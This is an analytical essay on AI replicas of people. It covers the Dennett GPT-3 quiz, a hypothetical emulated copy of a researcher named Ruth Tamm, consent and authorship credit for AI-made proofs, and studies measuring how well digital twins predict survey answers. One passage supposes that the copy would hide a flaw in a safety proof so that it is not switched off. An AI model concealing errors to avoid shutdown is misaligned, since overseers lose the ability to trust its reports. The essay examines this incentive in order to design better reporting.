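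Dennett wrote a short paragraph in answer to each of ten questions, on subjects such as God, free will and whether dogs feel pain. The researchers gave the model the same questions, formatted as an interview awaiting Dennett's reply. They ended each of the model's replies at the first full stop where it was about as long as his. They discarded about a third of the replies because they were too short or contained the word "Interviewer" or "Dennett", and kept the first four that passed, regardless of quality. They also made the quotation marks and dashes uniform so that nobody could use punctuation to guess which answers were Dennett's.

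Three groups then tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Results*, gives the scores.

| Group | People | Average number correct | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates recruited online | 98 | 1.2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Readers of Schwitzgebel's blog | 302 | 4.8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 5.1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Schwitzgebel and Strasser had expected the experts to get at least eight of the ten right. Only one got nine, and nobody got ten. The typical expert did about as well as someone who recognised four of Dennett's answers and guessed the other six, which would give a score of 5.2 on average. The blog readers nearly matched the experts, probably because most had read more than a hundred pages of Dennett and many had graduate degrees in philosophy.

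These scores make the model look better than it was, because it had four chances to produce an answer that seemed more like Dennett than his own, and only one had to succeed. When the experts rated how much each answer resembled him on a five-point scale, his own answers averaged 3.5 and the model's averaged 2.3. The experts also couldn't ask follow-up questions, and Schwitzgebel had no doubt that in a longer exchange they would soon have realised they weren't talking to Dennett.

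That was true of GPT-3, which had no memory and could handle only about 1,500 words at a time, but it is a poor guide to newer models. Participants in the 2026 test by Wellyanto and colleagues could chat back and forth and still couldn't reliably pick out the real person.

### The answer that sounded more like Dennett

The experts did worst when asked whether anyone could build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett had answered that today's smart machines don't have beliefs, because they can't act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to "have a baby". Five of the 25 experts chose this answer. Eleven chose one of the model's answers, according to which some robots already have beliefs. That answer mentioned Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist whom Dennett liked to cite.

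Schwitzgebel (2025), in *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, defends the experts. In the 1970s and 1980s Dennett was famous for holding that having beliefs just means behaving in ways people can predict by assuming beliefs, desires and rationality. A chess program qualifies, since the easiest way to predict its moves is to suppose that it wants to protect its queen. Dennett became more sceptical about AI late in his career but wrote much less about this, so the model learned mainly from his earlier work. Schwitzgebel concludes that a replica is a snapshot of a person's output, or an average of it. When a reader suggested giving recent writing more weight in training, Schwitzgebel agreed that this should be possible but warned that relying too heavily on a small body of text could make the results strange or unstable.

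Dennett may not have changed his mind as much as this suggests. Schwitzgebel mentions in his 2022 post that Dennett wished he had added a sentence to his answer, because he still held that chess computers are agents of a very limited sort. If so, the model's answer was partly right about Dennett's view, and his own answer gave a misleading impression of it. He had written something short and witty, knowing that people would compare it with a computer's attempts.

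Ruth will sometimes do this too. If the laboratory compares the copy's answers with whatever she writes one afternoon, it may mark the copy down for an answer that is closer to her considered view than her own was. She should have a chance to correct her answers, but only before she sees the copy's.

Strasser and colleagues asked the model four times what Dennett would say about whether AI could ever have "phenomenal consciousness", the felt quality of experience. Two answers leaned towards yes and two towards no. None included the point they thought Dennett would make, that AI consciousness is possible in principle but the phrase "phenomenal consciousness" is misleading. Someone who wanted Dennett's apparent support for either side could therefore have got it by asking again.

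### What Dennett could vouch for

Dennett told Vice that most of the machine's answers were pretty good, that a few were nonsense, and that a few of the best "say something I would sign on to without further ado". His agreement with those answers doesn't show that he had ever said such things, or that he would have said them if asked.

Searching Dennett's books would be a more reliable way to check whether he had said something than relying on his memory. But whether the original has said something is of little interest when a copy is supposed to do research. Schwitzgebel's student Bhavya Sharma, who has built a replica of Schwitzgebel called e-Schwitz, argues that replicas have to trade fidelity against novelty. A perfectly faithful replica could only quote the original. The laboratory wants Ruth's copy to say things she has never said, so it can't check the copy's most valuable work against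 her papers.

A claim about what Dennett would have said is a prediction, and he was only one of the people who could make it. Strasser and colleagues warn of a possible gap between what an author claims he would say and what experts think he would say. They worried that a model might fool the experts. But the author can also be wrong about himself, as people are when they swear never to do something and then do it.

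Dennett had authority only over whether he now agreed with an answer. If he understood it and sincerely accepted it, nobody else could overrule him on that. But agreement is weak evidence that a copy is faithful. Ruth would agree with most of what any competent colleague says about her field. She might also accept an argument that neither she nor the Ruth of March would have thought of. And the copy's reasons may change her mind as she reads them, so her signature may only show that the copy is persuasive.

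People may adjust their behaviour to fit their duplicates. Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Clones*, interviewed 32 people about AI versions of social media users that could post and chat on their behalf. They found that users tended to behave more like their clones to avoid awkward mismatches. Most of these clones existed only as designs in a workbook, so the finding is mainly about what people expect to do. Such adjustment would be a serious problem in a validator. If colleagues have spent six months quoting the copy's opinions as Ruth's, she may find it easier to adopt the opinions than to correct everyone, and the copy would then seem more accurate than it was.

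Dennett at least wrote his answers before the model produced any, and Ruth should do the same. The laboratory should also make her explain what she means when she rejects an answer. If the copy reports a flaw in her 2019 paper and she replies "That isn't my view", she is probably telling the truth, but the paper could still be wrong.

### Permission and "counterfeit people"

Dennett also had a veto. The researchers asked his permission before building the model, agreed to publish none of its text without his consent, and didn't let outsiders use it directly. He evidently let them publish a quiz with many answers he would not have given. It is mildly encouraging that he didn't use his control to protect himself, but he had very little to lose. The model couldn't take his job or accuse him of anything, and everyone who took the quiz knew that a computer had written most of the answers. Dennett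 died in 2024, so nobody can now ask him whether he agrees with a new answer from the model.

Dennett was much harsher about imitations that people might not recognise. He called GPT-3 "a sort of automatic plagiarist" and wanted laws against some of its uses. In a 2023 essay in The Atlantic, quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called for a ban on creating "counterfeit people" or passing them along. He proposed a watermark like the one that protects banknotes, with "horrific penalties" for disabling it. His main fear was the loss of trust, and in Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett's Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023), he predicted a world in which people no longer know whose testimony to believe.

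Some commenters at Daily Nous thought Dennett had undermined himself. They reasoned that if believing things is just a matter of being usefully predictable as a believer, then an imitation that people find it useful to treat as real seems to have a claim to be real. Another commenter answered that Dennett never said being predictable in this way makes something a person. Someone else pointed out that even if an AI had beliefs, it could still be wrong to let it pose as human.

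That last reply seems right and would apply to Ruth's copy. Dennett objected to things that pass for people they are not. A copy that introduced itself as a copy would not be counterfeit, however much it thought like her. If it answered Ruth's email as Ruth, it would deceive the person who got the reply, even if it sincerely felt that it was Ruth.

### The forged cheque

Kirkpatrick (2026) argues in *Deepfakes at Face Value* that it matters who produced the words attributed to a person, even if they are accurate. In Kirkpatrick's example, A owes B £50 and intends to pay, but B first steals A's chequebook, forges a cheque for that amount and cashes it. B has received only what A owed, but has still wronged A, because it was up to A to make the payment. Kirkpatrick argues that deepfakes, which use AI to put someone's face or voice into a recording, can similarly wrong a person even if they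 are accurate, do no damage and stay on the maker's computer.

The argument draws on what the philosopher David Owens calls authority interests. People want to decide certain things themselves, whether or not the outcome benefits them. Someone who walks across your land without harming it still wrongs you, because you get to decide who walks there. Kirkpatrick thinks people have such an interest in the use of their faces and voices, and that it comes from a deeper interest in authorship, in being "the sole origin of the actions and performances attributed to our identity". A deepfake makes people appear to do something they didn't choose to do. Kirkpatrick thinks a disclaimer doesn't fix this, just as admitting to a forgery doesn't make it permissible.

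Kirkpatrick concedes that some readers will see nothing wrong with a deepfake that nobody else ever sees, and says the account is for readers who already object to it. The example of the cheque is more convincing, perhaps because a cheque has practical consequences. Evidence to a parliamentary committee and a signature on a safety report have them too, so the argument fits the acts a laboratory would care about better than it fits a secret deepfake.

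It also applies fairly easily to a language model. If somebody had published the model's text as Dennett's without asking him, they would have attributed words to him that neither he nor anyone else had meant. But Ruth's copy, if it has a mind, means what it says. When it tells the committee that a company shouldn't release a new AI model, nobody has forced Ruth to say anything.

The copy would have the same interest in authorship as Ruth. It could reasonably object if she rewrote its evidence and submitted it as the copy's opinion. While both go by "Ruth Tamm", neither can be the only source of what people attribute to that name. Kirkpatrick's argument can't be used to favour Ruth unless she has some further claim to the name, such as her unbroken history. But both can be sole authors if they use different names, so the argument gives Ruth a good reason to insist on separate signatures but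 not to silence the copy.

Suppose the copy pays one of Ruth's old bills with a cheque from her account. It remembers running up the bill and opening the account, and it signs as it always has. Ruth can still complain that she didn't authorise the payment. But the copy is less like B, who knew he had no right to write the cheque he forged, than like a man who uses his ex-wife's chequebook because he has forgotten that they no longer share an account. Giving the copy its own account may be enough to solve the problem.

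A label would also be more useful on the copy's statements than on a deepfake. "Statement by the copy made from Ruth Tamm in March" attributes the words to the copy, which chose them, while a deepfake with a disclaimer still shows someone doing something they never chose to do. The copy would still be relying on Ruth's reputation, though it also remembers earning it.

In *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems*, Kozlovski and Makhortykh (2025) discuss the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm's conditions for acceptably making and using a digital duplicate of a person. The person must give informed consent to the duplicate's creation and continuing use, and the duplicate must do at least a little good. People who interact with it must know that it is a duplicate, somebody must take precautions against harm, and the situation must not require the real person. Kozlovski and Makhortykh ask whether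 a person can later withdraw consent.

A person should probably be able to withdraw consent to a model like Dennett's, since the worst outcome is that somebody deletes a file. But if Ruth withdrew her consent to the copy's existence, she would be asking the laboratory to end it, which should not be her decision. She could still withdraw permission to use her name. The copy also remembers giving the original consent, and it might have changed its mind about the terms.

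### A journalist against her imitation

Other people have found duplicates of themselves that they never agreed to. In 2025 the writing software Grammarly launched Expert Review, a feature that gave paying users AI-generated comments "inspired by" writers and scholars. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* reports that they included Stephen King, Steven Pinker and more obscure academics, and that none of them appear to have given permission. Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting 'Expert' Feedback* (2026) reports that the investigative journalist Julia Angwin learned from another journalist's work that Grammarly was using her name. On 11 March 2026 she sued Superhuman, Grammarly's owner, in a proposed class action. The company announced the same day that it was shutting the feature down.

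Angwin complained about the quality of the advice as well as the lack of permission. In LegalReader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over "Expert Review" AI Feature* (2026), she said the edits attributed to her "were making the sentences worse, more complex". *Grammarly expert review ai saga* (2026) quotes someone whose name had appeared on invented advice: "This isn't anything I ever said. It's not something I would ever say."

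Anyone could check the first of those sentences. The feature linked to sources, but many of the links were broken or led to pages with no editing advice. The second sentence is a prediction by someone with an obvious stake, since nobody wants their name on bad advice. It is still easy to believe because the company had so little evidence on its side. A dispute between Ruth and her copy would be much less one-sided because the copy would have her memories.

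The Language Log post *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* quotes Grammarly's published disclaimer that naming the experts did not imply any affiliation or endorsement. The disclaimer did not satisfy Angwin, and Kirkpatrick's argument suggests why it shouldn't have.

Angwin's suit accuses the company of violating her privacy. American law also recognises a right of publicity, which gives people varying degrees of control over the commercial use of their names and likenesses. Kirkpatrick describes the case of Zacchini, a performer whose act was being fired from a cannon. A broadcaster showed the act without his permission, and in 1977 the Supreme Court sided with Zacchini, partly because performers need an economic reason to develop an act. Kirkpatrick also cites *Waits v. Frito-Lay*, which the singer Tom Waits won in 1992 over an advertisement that used an imitator of his voice. Waits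 won even though the imitator was a person with his own views, so even if Ruth's copy had a mind, that probably wouldn't entitle it to advertise things in her voice.

However, the right of publicity mostly covers commercial use. It might protect Ruth if the laboratory sold "reviews by Ruth Tamm" that the copy had written, but it would do much less about what the copy tells a parliamentary committee, because that isn't commercial.

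The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to see, correct and delete their personal data. Methuku and Myakala (2025), in *Digital Doppelgangers*, point out that this may not fully cover a duplicate that is already in wide use. For an emulation, the same rights could also reach too far. The copy's memory of leaving out awkward results in 2018 is arguably data about Ruth, so she might ask the laboratory to "correct" it. If she asked the laboratory to delete all her data, she could be asking it to end the copy. The copy could reply that the memories are also about itself, and the right to delete one's own data offers little help when two people claim the same data.

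### Two opinions for the committee

When the committee asks for Dr Tamm's opinion in November, Ruth and the copy disagree, though they would presumably have given the same answer in March.

Ruth may say that a living person is entitled to change her mind and still speak for herself. Most people would accept this in Dennett's case. The model sounded more like the famous Dennett of the 1980s than he did, and nobody concluded that it should speak for him. But Ruth's copy has changed its mind too, by thinking. In a comment that Schwitzgebel reports, the philosopher Aaron Zimmerman suggested that Dennett had come to his later view of robots through further thought, and that an AI would have to question itself to do the same. Unlike the Dennett model, Ruth's copy can do this, and it has had far more time for it than she has.

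This makes Ruth's job as validator much harder. She can judge fairly reliably whether the copy's answer could have been hers in March, but to judge whether it would be hers now, if she had read and thought about everything the copy has, she would have to go through its work. If the work persuades her, the committee gets its single opinion after all. If it doesn't, the copy's argument may be weak, or she may have a private reason not to accept it, such as having already told her colleagues that the model was safe.

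So the committee should hear both of them, under different names and with a date on each statement. Either can give evidence about what Ruth Tamm thought in March, though her emails from that month would be better evidence. Each can speak only for itself about what it thinks now. Being the real Ruth would not give either of them any authority on whether the model is safe.

If the two agreed, the committee should not count them as two independent experts, because they probably share many blind spots. Their disagreement is more informative. What they learned before March can't explain it alone, so the committee should ask each of them what has happened since. The copy may have read a paper that Ruth missed, or Ruth may have run an experiment that the copy hasn't seen. Either might change their mind again after hearing what the other has learned.

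## Language models trained on a scholar's own papers and the question of credit

When Ruth's emulated copy finishes the proof she spent six years on, somebody has to decide whose names go on it, because a theorem usually has one list of authors. Academics have already faced a milder version of this problem with language models trained on their own papers.

### AUTOGEN

In 2023 Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues described AUTOGEN, a version of GPT-3 that they had trained further on their own publications. They trained three models on one person's work each, and a fourth on the work of all three people. The models wrote sections of real and hypothetical research papers. The group judged that the quality varied more than that of ordinary GPT-3, but that many of the outputs were better in format, style, overall quality and new ideas.

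GPT-3 is now far out of date. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published computer-checked proofs of a conjecture from 1979 within hours of each other, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. But the question AUTOGEN raised about credit is still open. If a model trained on your papers produces a good idea, is the idea partly yours? The question is harder for the fourth model, because none of the three scholars could claim its ideas just by pointing to the training data.

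In *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs* (2024), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues replied to critics who worried about bias, conformity and lower standards. They recommended co-creation, in which scholars shape, select and present what the models produce. This would give a scholar some claim to the result, though selecting a good paragraph is less of an achievement than writing one.

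The group also argued that it should be harder to earn full credit for a good result produced with AI, because using AI takes less effort, skill and creativity, but that someone who carelessly publishes something harmful is at fault however they produced it. They predicted an "achievement gap", in which people use AI to produce valuable things that nobody can claim as an achievement.

### Robin's blog post

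Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested these ideas on 1,802 people in 2023: 448 in Britain, 463 in the United States, 603 in China and 288 in Singapore. Each person read one of six short stories in which a character called Robin skims a blog post and then publishes it. Robin has either written the post without AI, used a standard model such as ChatGPT, or used a model trained on Robin's earlier writing, and the post either helps many people or spreads harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved from 0 to 100.

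This table compares the average ratings for using each kind of model with those for writing the post without AI. It leaves out Singapore, where a programming error spoiled the stories without AI.

| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, model of own writing | Blame, standard model | Blame, model of own writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | −18.5 | −4.2 | +11.4 | +13.2 |
| United States | −24.7 | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
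| China | −11.8 | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

Using a standard model clearly reduced the credit Robin received in all three countries, but didn't clearly reduce the blame in any of them. In Britain it increased the blame. The group had predicted this asymmetry.

Robin regained much of the credit when the model was trained on Robin's own writing. Robin's credit was 14.3 points higher than with a standard model in Britain and 17.6 points higher in both the United States and Singapore, which are fairly large effects (0.58, 0.68 and 0.68 standard deviations). In China the difference was only 5.1 points, or 0.26 standard deviations, and could have been chance. The kind of model made little difference to blame. Chinese participants blamed Robin 5.3 points more for using the personal model, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for participants' experience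 with AI and attitudes to technology.

Earp and colleagues say that Robin got about as much credit with the personal model as with no AI. The data are a little less encouraging, because credit was lower with the personal model in all three comparisons. None of the drops was statistically significant, but the Chinese one came close.

They also found that participants gave more blame than credit in every version of the story, even when Robin used no AI, so AI can't be the whole explanation. This result is weaker evidence for the asymmetry because, as the researchers acknowledge, credit and blame ratings may not be comparable.

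Some participants said that a personal model relies on Robin's own past work. It does in part, but such a model has usually learned most of what it knows from other people's writing before it is trained on Robin's. Commenting on blame, an American participant wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

*Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty* reports a similar effect for paintings in two British studies with 774 participants. People gave an artist more credit, and a stronger claim to authorship and commercial rights, if they believed the artist had used a model trained on the artist's own work.

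These experiments suggest that the public would give Ruth quite a lot of credit for a proof by a digital duplicate trained on her papers. They are a poorer guide to an emulated researcher, who might want some of the credit, because participants could credit only Robin. They credited Robin mainly for past work, and Ruth's copy remembers doing hers, so the same reason would support crediting the copy. The result about blame carries over more easily. If Ruth skims the copy's proof and publishes it under her name, she can expect people to blame her for the mistakes.

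### Who signs a theorem in 2026

Mathematicians now have to decide how to credit AI in real papers. Abrishami found that the share of maths preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August (*In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). Six per cent of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. By late November about half of new papers disclosed some contribution from AI, according to Quanta's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, which describes a three-way disagreement over credit. The Leiden Declaration reserves credit for humans, OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

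Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026), in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, call on mathematicians to "affirm the humanity of authorship". In their view, human authors should take full responsibility for a proof's correctness and for citing earlier work, even if a machine produced the argument. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

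OpenAI's authorship practice became controversial in May, when it published a disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture with "OpenAI" as the only author. In *Authorship in the AI Age* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected to a blog post naming the employees who had prompted the model and checked the proof, because he considered the result an achievement of the whole company. Fortnow agreed in this case, and compared the paper to the one on the Higgs boson, which lists "ATLAS Collaboration" as the author and nearly three thousand names at the end. He thought OpenAI should also list everyone who worked on the model. Once a company releases a model to the public, however, he would treat it as a tool and not list the company as an author on other people's papers.

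OpenAI later defended its position in a statement that the mathematician Michael Harris quotes in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, saying that it took responsibility for the correctness of its proofs but that it would be misleading to claim human authorship for an argument generated entirely by AI. One of the declaration's authors complained privately to Harris that this was a clever way to take "all responsibility and no credit".

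Some people who work with AI follow none of these three practices. Yates (2026) reports in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as discovered "working with Claude". In *What does generative AI mean for science?*, Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett describe a physics paper from February 2026 that lists OpenAI's Kevin Weil as a co-author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2.

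Harris regards rules about authorship as political decisions that no general definition of an author can settle. Physicists have treated them that way. Silicon Reckoner also describes the 1988 policy of a large particle detector collaboration at Stanford, which made every physicist in the collaboration an author of its physics papers and added the engineers to the first one. The collaboration published this policy several years before it took any measurements. Ruth could likewise publish a policy in March, while there is no proof to fight over.

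None of these parties dealt with an AI system that remembered being a mathematician and wanted its name on the paper. It isn't clear how the Leiden Declaration would apply to Ruth's copy. The declaration says credit belongs to "humans within the mathematical community" and not to automated systems, and the copy has a fair claim to be both a former human and an automated system.

### Three ways to credit one theorem

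Suppose Ruth has the main idea for a proof in February and writes it in her notebook. The laboratory copies her in March. By June the copy has worked on the proof for fifteen months of its own time and finished it, while Ruth has been busy with something else.

One way to divide the credit is by labour. The copy did all the work after March, but Ruth's six years before March are harder to allocate, because Parfit's, Lewis's and Nozick's accounts of personal identity differ on who can claim them. If those 72 months belong to Ruth alone, she did 72 of the 87 months and gets 83 per cent of the credit. If she and the copy share the earlier months equally, the copy gets 59 per cent. If nobody now alive can claim them, the copy gets all the credit.

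The copy therefore gains most if the laboratory starts counting in March. It would also prefer to count the months it experienced rather than the three that passed on the calendar. But time is a crude measure of achievement. A copy that found the proof in a week would get almost no credit under a rule that counted only time, though most mathematicians would find the faster work more impressive.

Another way is to credit the source of the idea. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes subtracting everything that standard AI tools could have reproduced and crediting people for what only they could contribute, such as choosing the problem or making a decisive observation. This seems to favour Ruth, because the idea is in her notebook, in her handwriting.

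The copy also remembers having the idea. The notebook proves that somebody had it before the copying, but not which of the two inherited it. The notebook is more useful for identifying later ideas. If the copy thought of an essential lemma in May, that idea belongs to the copy alone, and it may have been the decisive one, since Ruth had been stuck for years. The laboratory should therefore photograph the notebook on the day of the copying. Ruth's case is much stronger against a digital duplicate, which had no ideas in February and only learned hers from the page.

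Guo's rule would also leave Ruth with almost no credit for anything if the laboratory treated a faithful copy of her as a standard tool. The rule subtracts the tool's abilities from hers, and the copy could reproduce almost anything she could think of. Guo presumably has ordinary language models in mind, but the same problem may arise for other mathematicians as those models improve.

Even if Ruth owns the idea, she isn't automatically an author. Fortnow points out that mathematicians cite the people whose work they rely on rather than list them as authors. The copy could publish alone and credit "R. Tamm, unpublished notes, February", though Ruth would probably be furious.

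The third rule gives credit to whoever can answer for errors. Bjerre (2026) defends it in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship* with a Danish example. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, had told the entrepreneur Martin Thorborg that if he used AI on his autobiography, he hadn't written it himself. Bjerre argues that an author has to be able to answer for a text but doesn't have to be its only source.

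Publishers already use a version of this rule. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance most publishers follow, bars AI tools from authorship because they can't take responsibility for a paper. These tools have no legal standing, so they also can't manage copyright or declare whether they have a conflict of interest. The Association for Computing Machinery requires each author to be an identifiable human who has made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for the work. Ruth could be the only author if her idea from February counts as a substantial contribution, but otherwise the paper may have no eligible author.

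But answering for a proof also means being able to explain it. Someone who can't explain a proof isn't in a good position to correct it, whatever is written on the copyright form. If someone asks why the lemma from May needs one of its assumptions, the copy can explain, while Ruth may have to ask the copy. The laboratory could test this by questioning them separately.

A reader of Harris's post argues that accountability is meaningful only if it matters to the party held accountable, and that it doesn't matter to software on a server. This is a good reason to deny authorship to a language model that doesn't care what anyone thinks of it, but not to a conscious emulation of Ruth, which would care about its reputation as much as she does. The legal obstacles would remain, but a legislature could remove them.

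Under today's publishing rules, Ruth would gain the most, perhaps taking all the credit for a proof she can't fully explain. This would be uncomfortably close to ghost authorship, which the Association for Computing Machinery forbids. If the rules instead required an author to explain the proof, regardless of legal standing, the copy would gain. Either way, the reader thinks that whoever takes credit for a publication should also take the blame for its faults. This would at least stop Ruth from accepting a prize for the theorem and then blaming the copy if the proof fails.

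Ruth and the copy may sometimes have less credit to divide. After OpenAI announced its disproof, the mathematician Will Sawin published an improved version as sole author. Similarly, if Ruth or the copy proves a narrow result and the other extends it, each could be the sole author of a paper, provided the first is willing to publish before the second has finished.

### Who would report a mistake

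Suppose the laboratory follows today's rules and gives Ruth all the credit. A computer has checked every step of the proof, so it probably contains no gap. But the theorem assumes that a model can't detect when somebody is testing it, and a month after publication there are signs that some models can. The theorem is true but no longer shows the test is safe to use.

If Ruth notices this first, she has a reason to keep quiet. Let C be the value of the credit to her, B the harm to her of being exposed as someone who missed or hid the mistake, and q the chance that someone else finds it. Suppose that if she reports the mistake, she loses the credit but avoids the disgrace, leaving her with 0. If she says nothing, she can expect (1 − q)C − qB. If she is purely selfish, she will report it only if q is greater than C/(B + C).

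If exposure would harm Ruth as much as the credit would benefit her, she speaks up only when the chance of discovery is above one half. In a field where few people can follow the proof, that chance might be one in ten, and she would speak up only if the harm were more than nine times the benefit. Ruth isn't purely selfish, but she may still persuade herself that the signs are ambiguous and that she should wait for better data.

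The copy has no credit to lose, so it can report the mistake more freely. But it also gains nothing by looking for mistakes, and it may not want to spend another month checking assumptions for a paper with somebody else's name on it. It could also be too eager to report faults, because it resents Ruth and every correction embarrasses her. Somebody would then have to work out which of its complaints mattered.

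The copy would be much less candid if it got the blame without the credit. As validator, Ruth could cite the mistake as evidence that the copy has become unreliable. If the laboratory might switch the copy off for that, the copy has a strong reason to hide the mistake. Ruth already has a reason to hide it, so under the rule nobody inside the project benefits from telling the truth.

Sharing the credit equally would be fairer, but it wouldn't make Ruth more willing to speak up. If her credit and her share of the blame both fall by half, C/(B + C) stays the same, so she needs just as high a chance of discovery before she speaks up. The copy would also have something to lose, so the joint publication that Ruth might arrange in March would end the quarrel over credit but give both authors a reason to protect the paper.

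A change in what mathematicians value could help more. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Etingof and Gerovitch want the profession to move away from an "ownership culture" based on priority and publication records. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, argues in *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the goal should be to enlarge public knowledge, whether humans or AI make the discoveries. If credit mattered less, C would fall, and Ruth would report a mistake even when others were unlikely to find it. But she built her career in the old culture, and the copy remembers doing so.

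In the meantime, the laboratory could reward corrections separately. Whoever finds a serious mistake would publish the correction under their own name and get credit for it, even if they wrote the original proof. In the example where exposure would hurt Ruth as much as the credit benefits her and the chance of discovery is one in ten, silence is worth 0.8 of the credit to her, so she would publish a correction only if it were worth more than that. The copy has no credit to lose, so it might report a mistake for a much smaller reward. It should be able to send the report to someone other than Ruth, and an honest mistake in its own work shouldn't count against it when the laboratory decides whether to keep it running.

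## Testing a digital duplicate against the person it imitates

If the laboratory will keep the copy running only while it is a good likeness of Ruth, somebody has to measure the likeness. Social scientists have already tested digital duplicates, usually called digital twins, of thousands of ordinary people, hoping the duplicates could answer surveys in people's place.

### The two-week retest

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to each of 1,052 Americans for two hours about their lives and views on current issues. To make each duplicate, the researchers put the person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate the person. The people and their duplicates then answered the same 177 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers attitudes and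 behaviour. Both groups also took a personality test, played five economic games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and took part in five experiments.

Two weeks later the people did it all again. On the survey, they repeated their own first answers 81.25% of the time, while the duplicates matched those first answers 68.85% of the time. Park and colleagues divided the duplicates' figure by the people's:

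68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

The duplicates predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers. Duplicates that knew only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 71%.

The correction is sensible, since it would be unfair to fault a duplicate for missing an answer that the person wouldn't give twice. But the corrected score is easy to misread, because random guessing would match 27% of the answers and get a corrected score of 0.33. Subtracting those 27 points from both figures before dividing gives the duplicates 0.77.

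A duplicate can score above 1. Suppose Ruth gives her considered view on yes-or-no questions 90% of the time and the opposite answer the rest of the time. Her answers on two occasions would agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A duplicate that always gave her considered view would match 90% of her first answers and score 0.90/0.82, or about 1.1. It would be a better guide to her opinions than her own answers on either occasion.

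Ruth could also exploit the correction by answering carelessly the second time if she wanted the copy to pass. If the copy matched 69% of her first answers, a drop in her own consistency from 81% to 70% would raise the unchanged copy's score from 0.85 to 0.99.

In a later version of the study, which used Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues built duplicates from surveys as well as interviews. These duplicates matched their people's answers 73% of the time, while the people repeated their own answers 80% of the time. Some of the matches were fairly easy, because the interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave the model some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. In the economic games, none of the prompted duplicates predicted a person's choices more closely than the average participant's choice did.

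### Right about the average, wrong about the person

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They created the duplicates by giving a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions. In 19 studies, they then asked 1,784 of the participants and their duplicates new questions on subjects such as hiring algorithms and misinformation.

The study measured accuracy by how far the duplicate's answer was from the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a duplicate that answered 6 when its person answered 5 would be off by a sixth of the range and score 0.833. The study also measured correlation, which is high if people who gave higher answers than others had duplicates that did the same.

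| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly higher than the 0.734 scored by a model that knows nothing about the person. The 500 answers helped the model somewhat in telling people apart, but its accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from that of a model given only 14 demographic facts.

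The duplicates did not match human averages especially well either. Their average answer was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human average, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking only ten people. The duplicates' answers were also too similar to each other on 154 of the 164 measures, and they tended to know the answers to factual questions that people got wrong. A laboratory would welcome a copy that knew more than Ruth, but the extra knowledge would have to count against it in a test of likeness.

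Duplicates can also reproduce a group's average response without predicting how individuals differ from it. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, reanalyzed 12 experiments that both people and their duplicates had completed. In one, changing how a choice was framed shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the duplicates' by 0.94. Once the researchers removed this shared shift, the correlation between people and their own duplicates was 0.003, so a participant's own duplicate predicted their answers almost no better than another participant's would have. The median correlation over the 12 experiments was 0.028. In the experiment with the highest correlation, 0.26, the duplicates got the direction of the average effect wrong.

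*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) argues that much of the accuracy in such studies comes from predicting the average answer to each question. In all four datasets it examines, predicting the average human answer for everyone would have beaten the duplicates by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

They also checked whether the departures from the average that the duplicates missed were real or mostly noise. In one dataset, people had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in these departures was stable. Most of this stable variation was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but coriander less. The duplicates recovered about a tenth of these question-specific views, while people's earlier answers recovered 58%. Fine-tuning two of the models on human answers made them worse at recovering these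 views.

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) report more favourable results in *Synthetic Personalities*. They made duplicates of 500 members of a German household survey and tested them on 183 questions they had held back. Their best accuracy was 78.8% and their best correlation was 0.59, about three times as high as in Peng's studies. The test questions came from the same survey as the information about each person, which probably made them easier than Peng's new ones.

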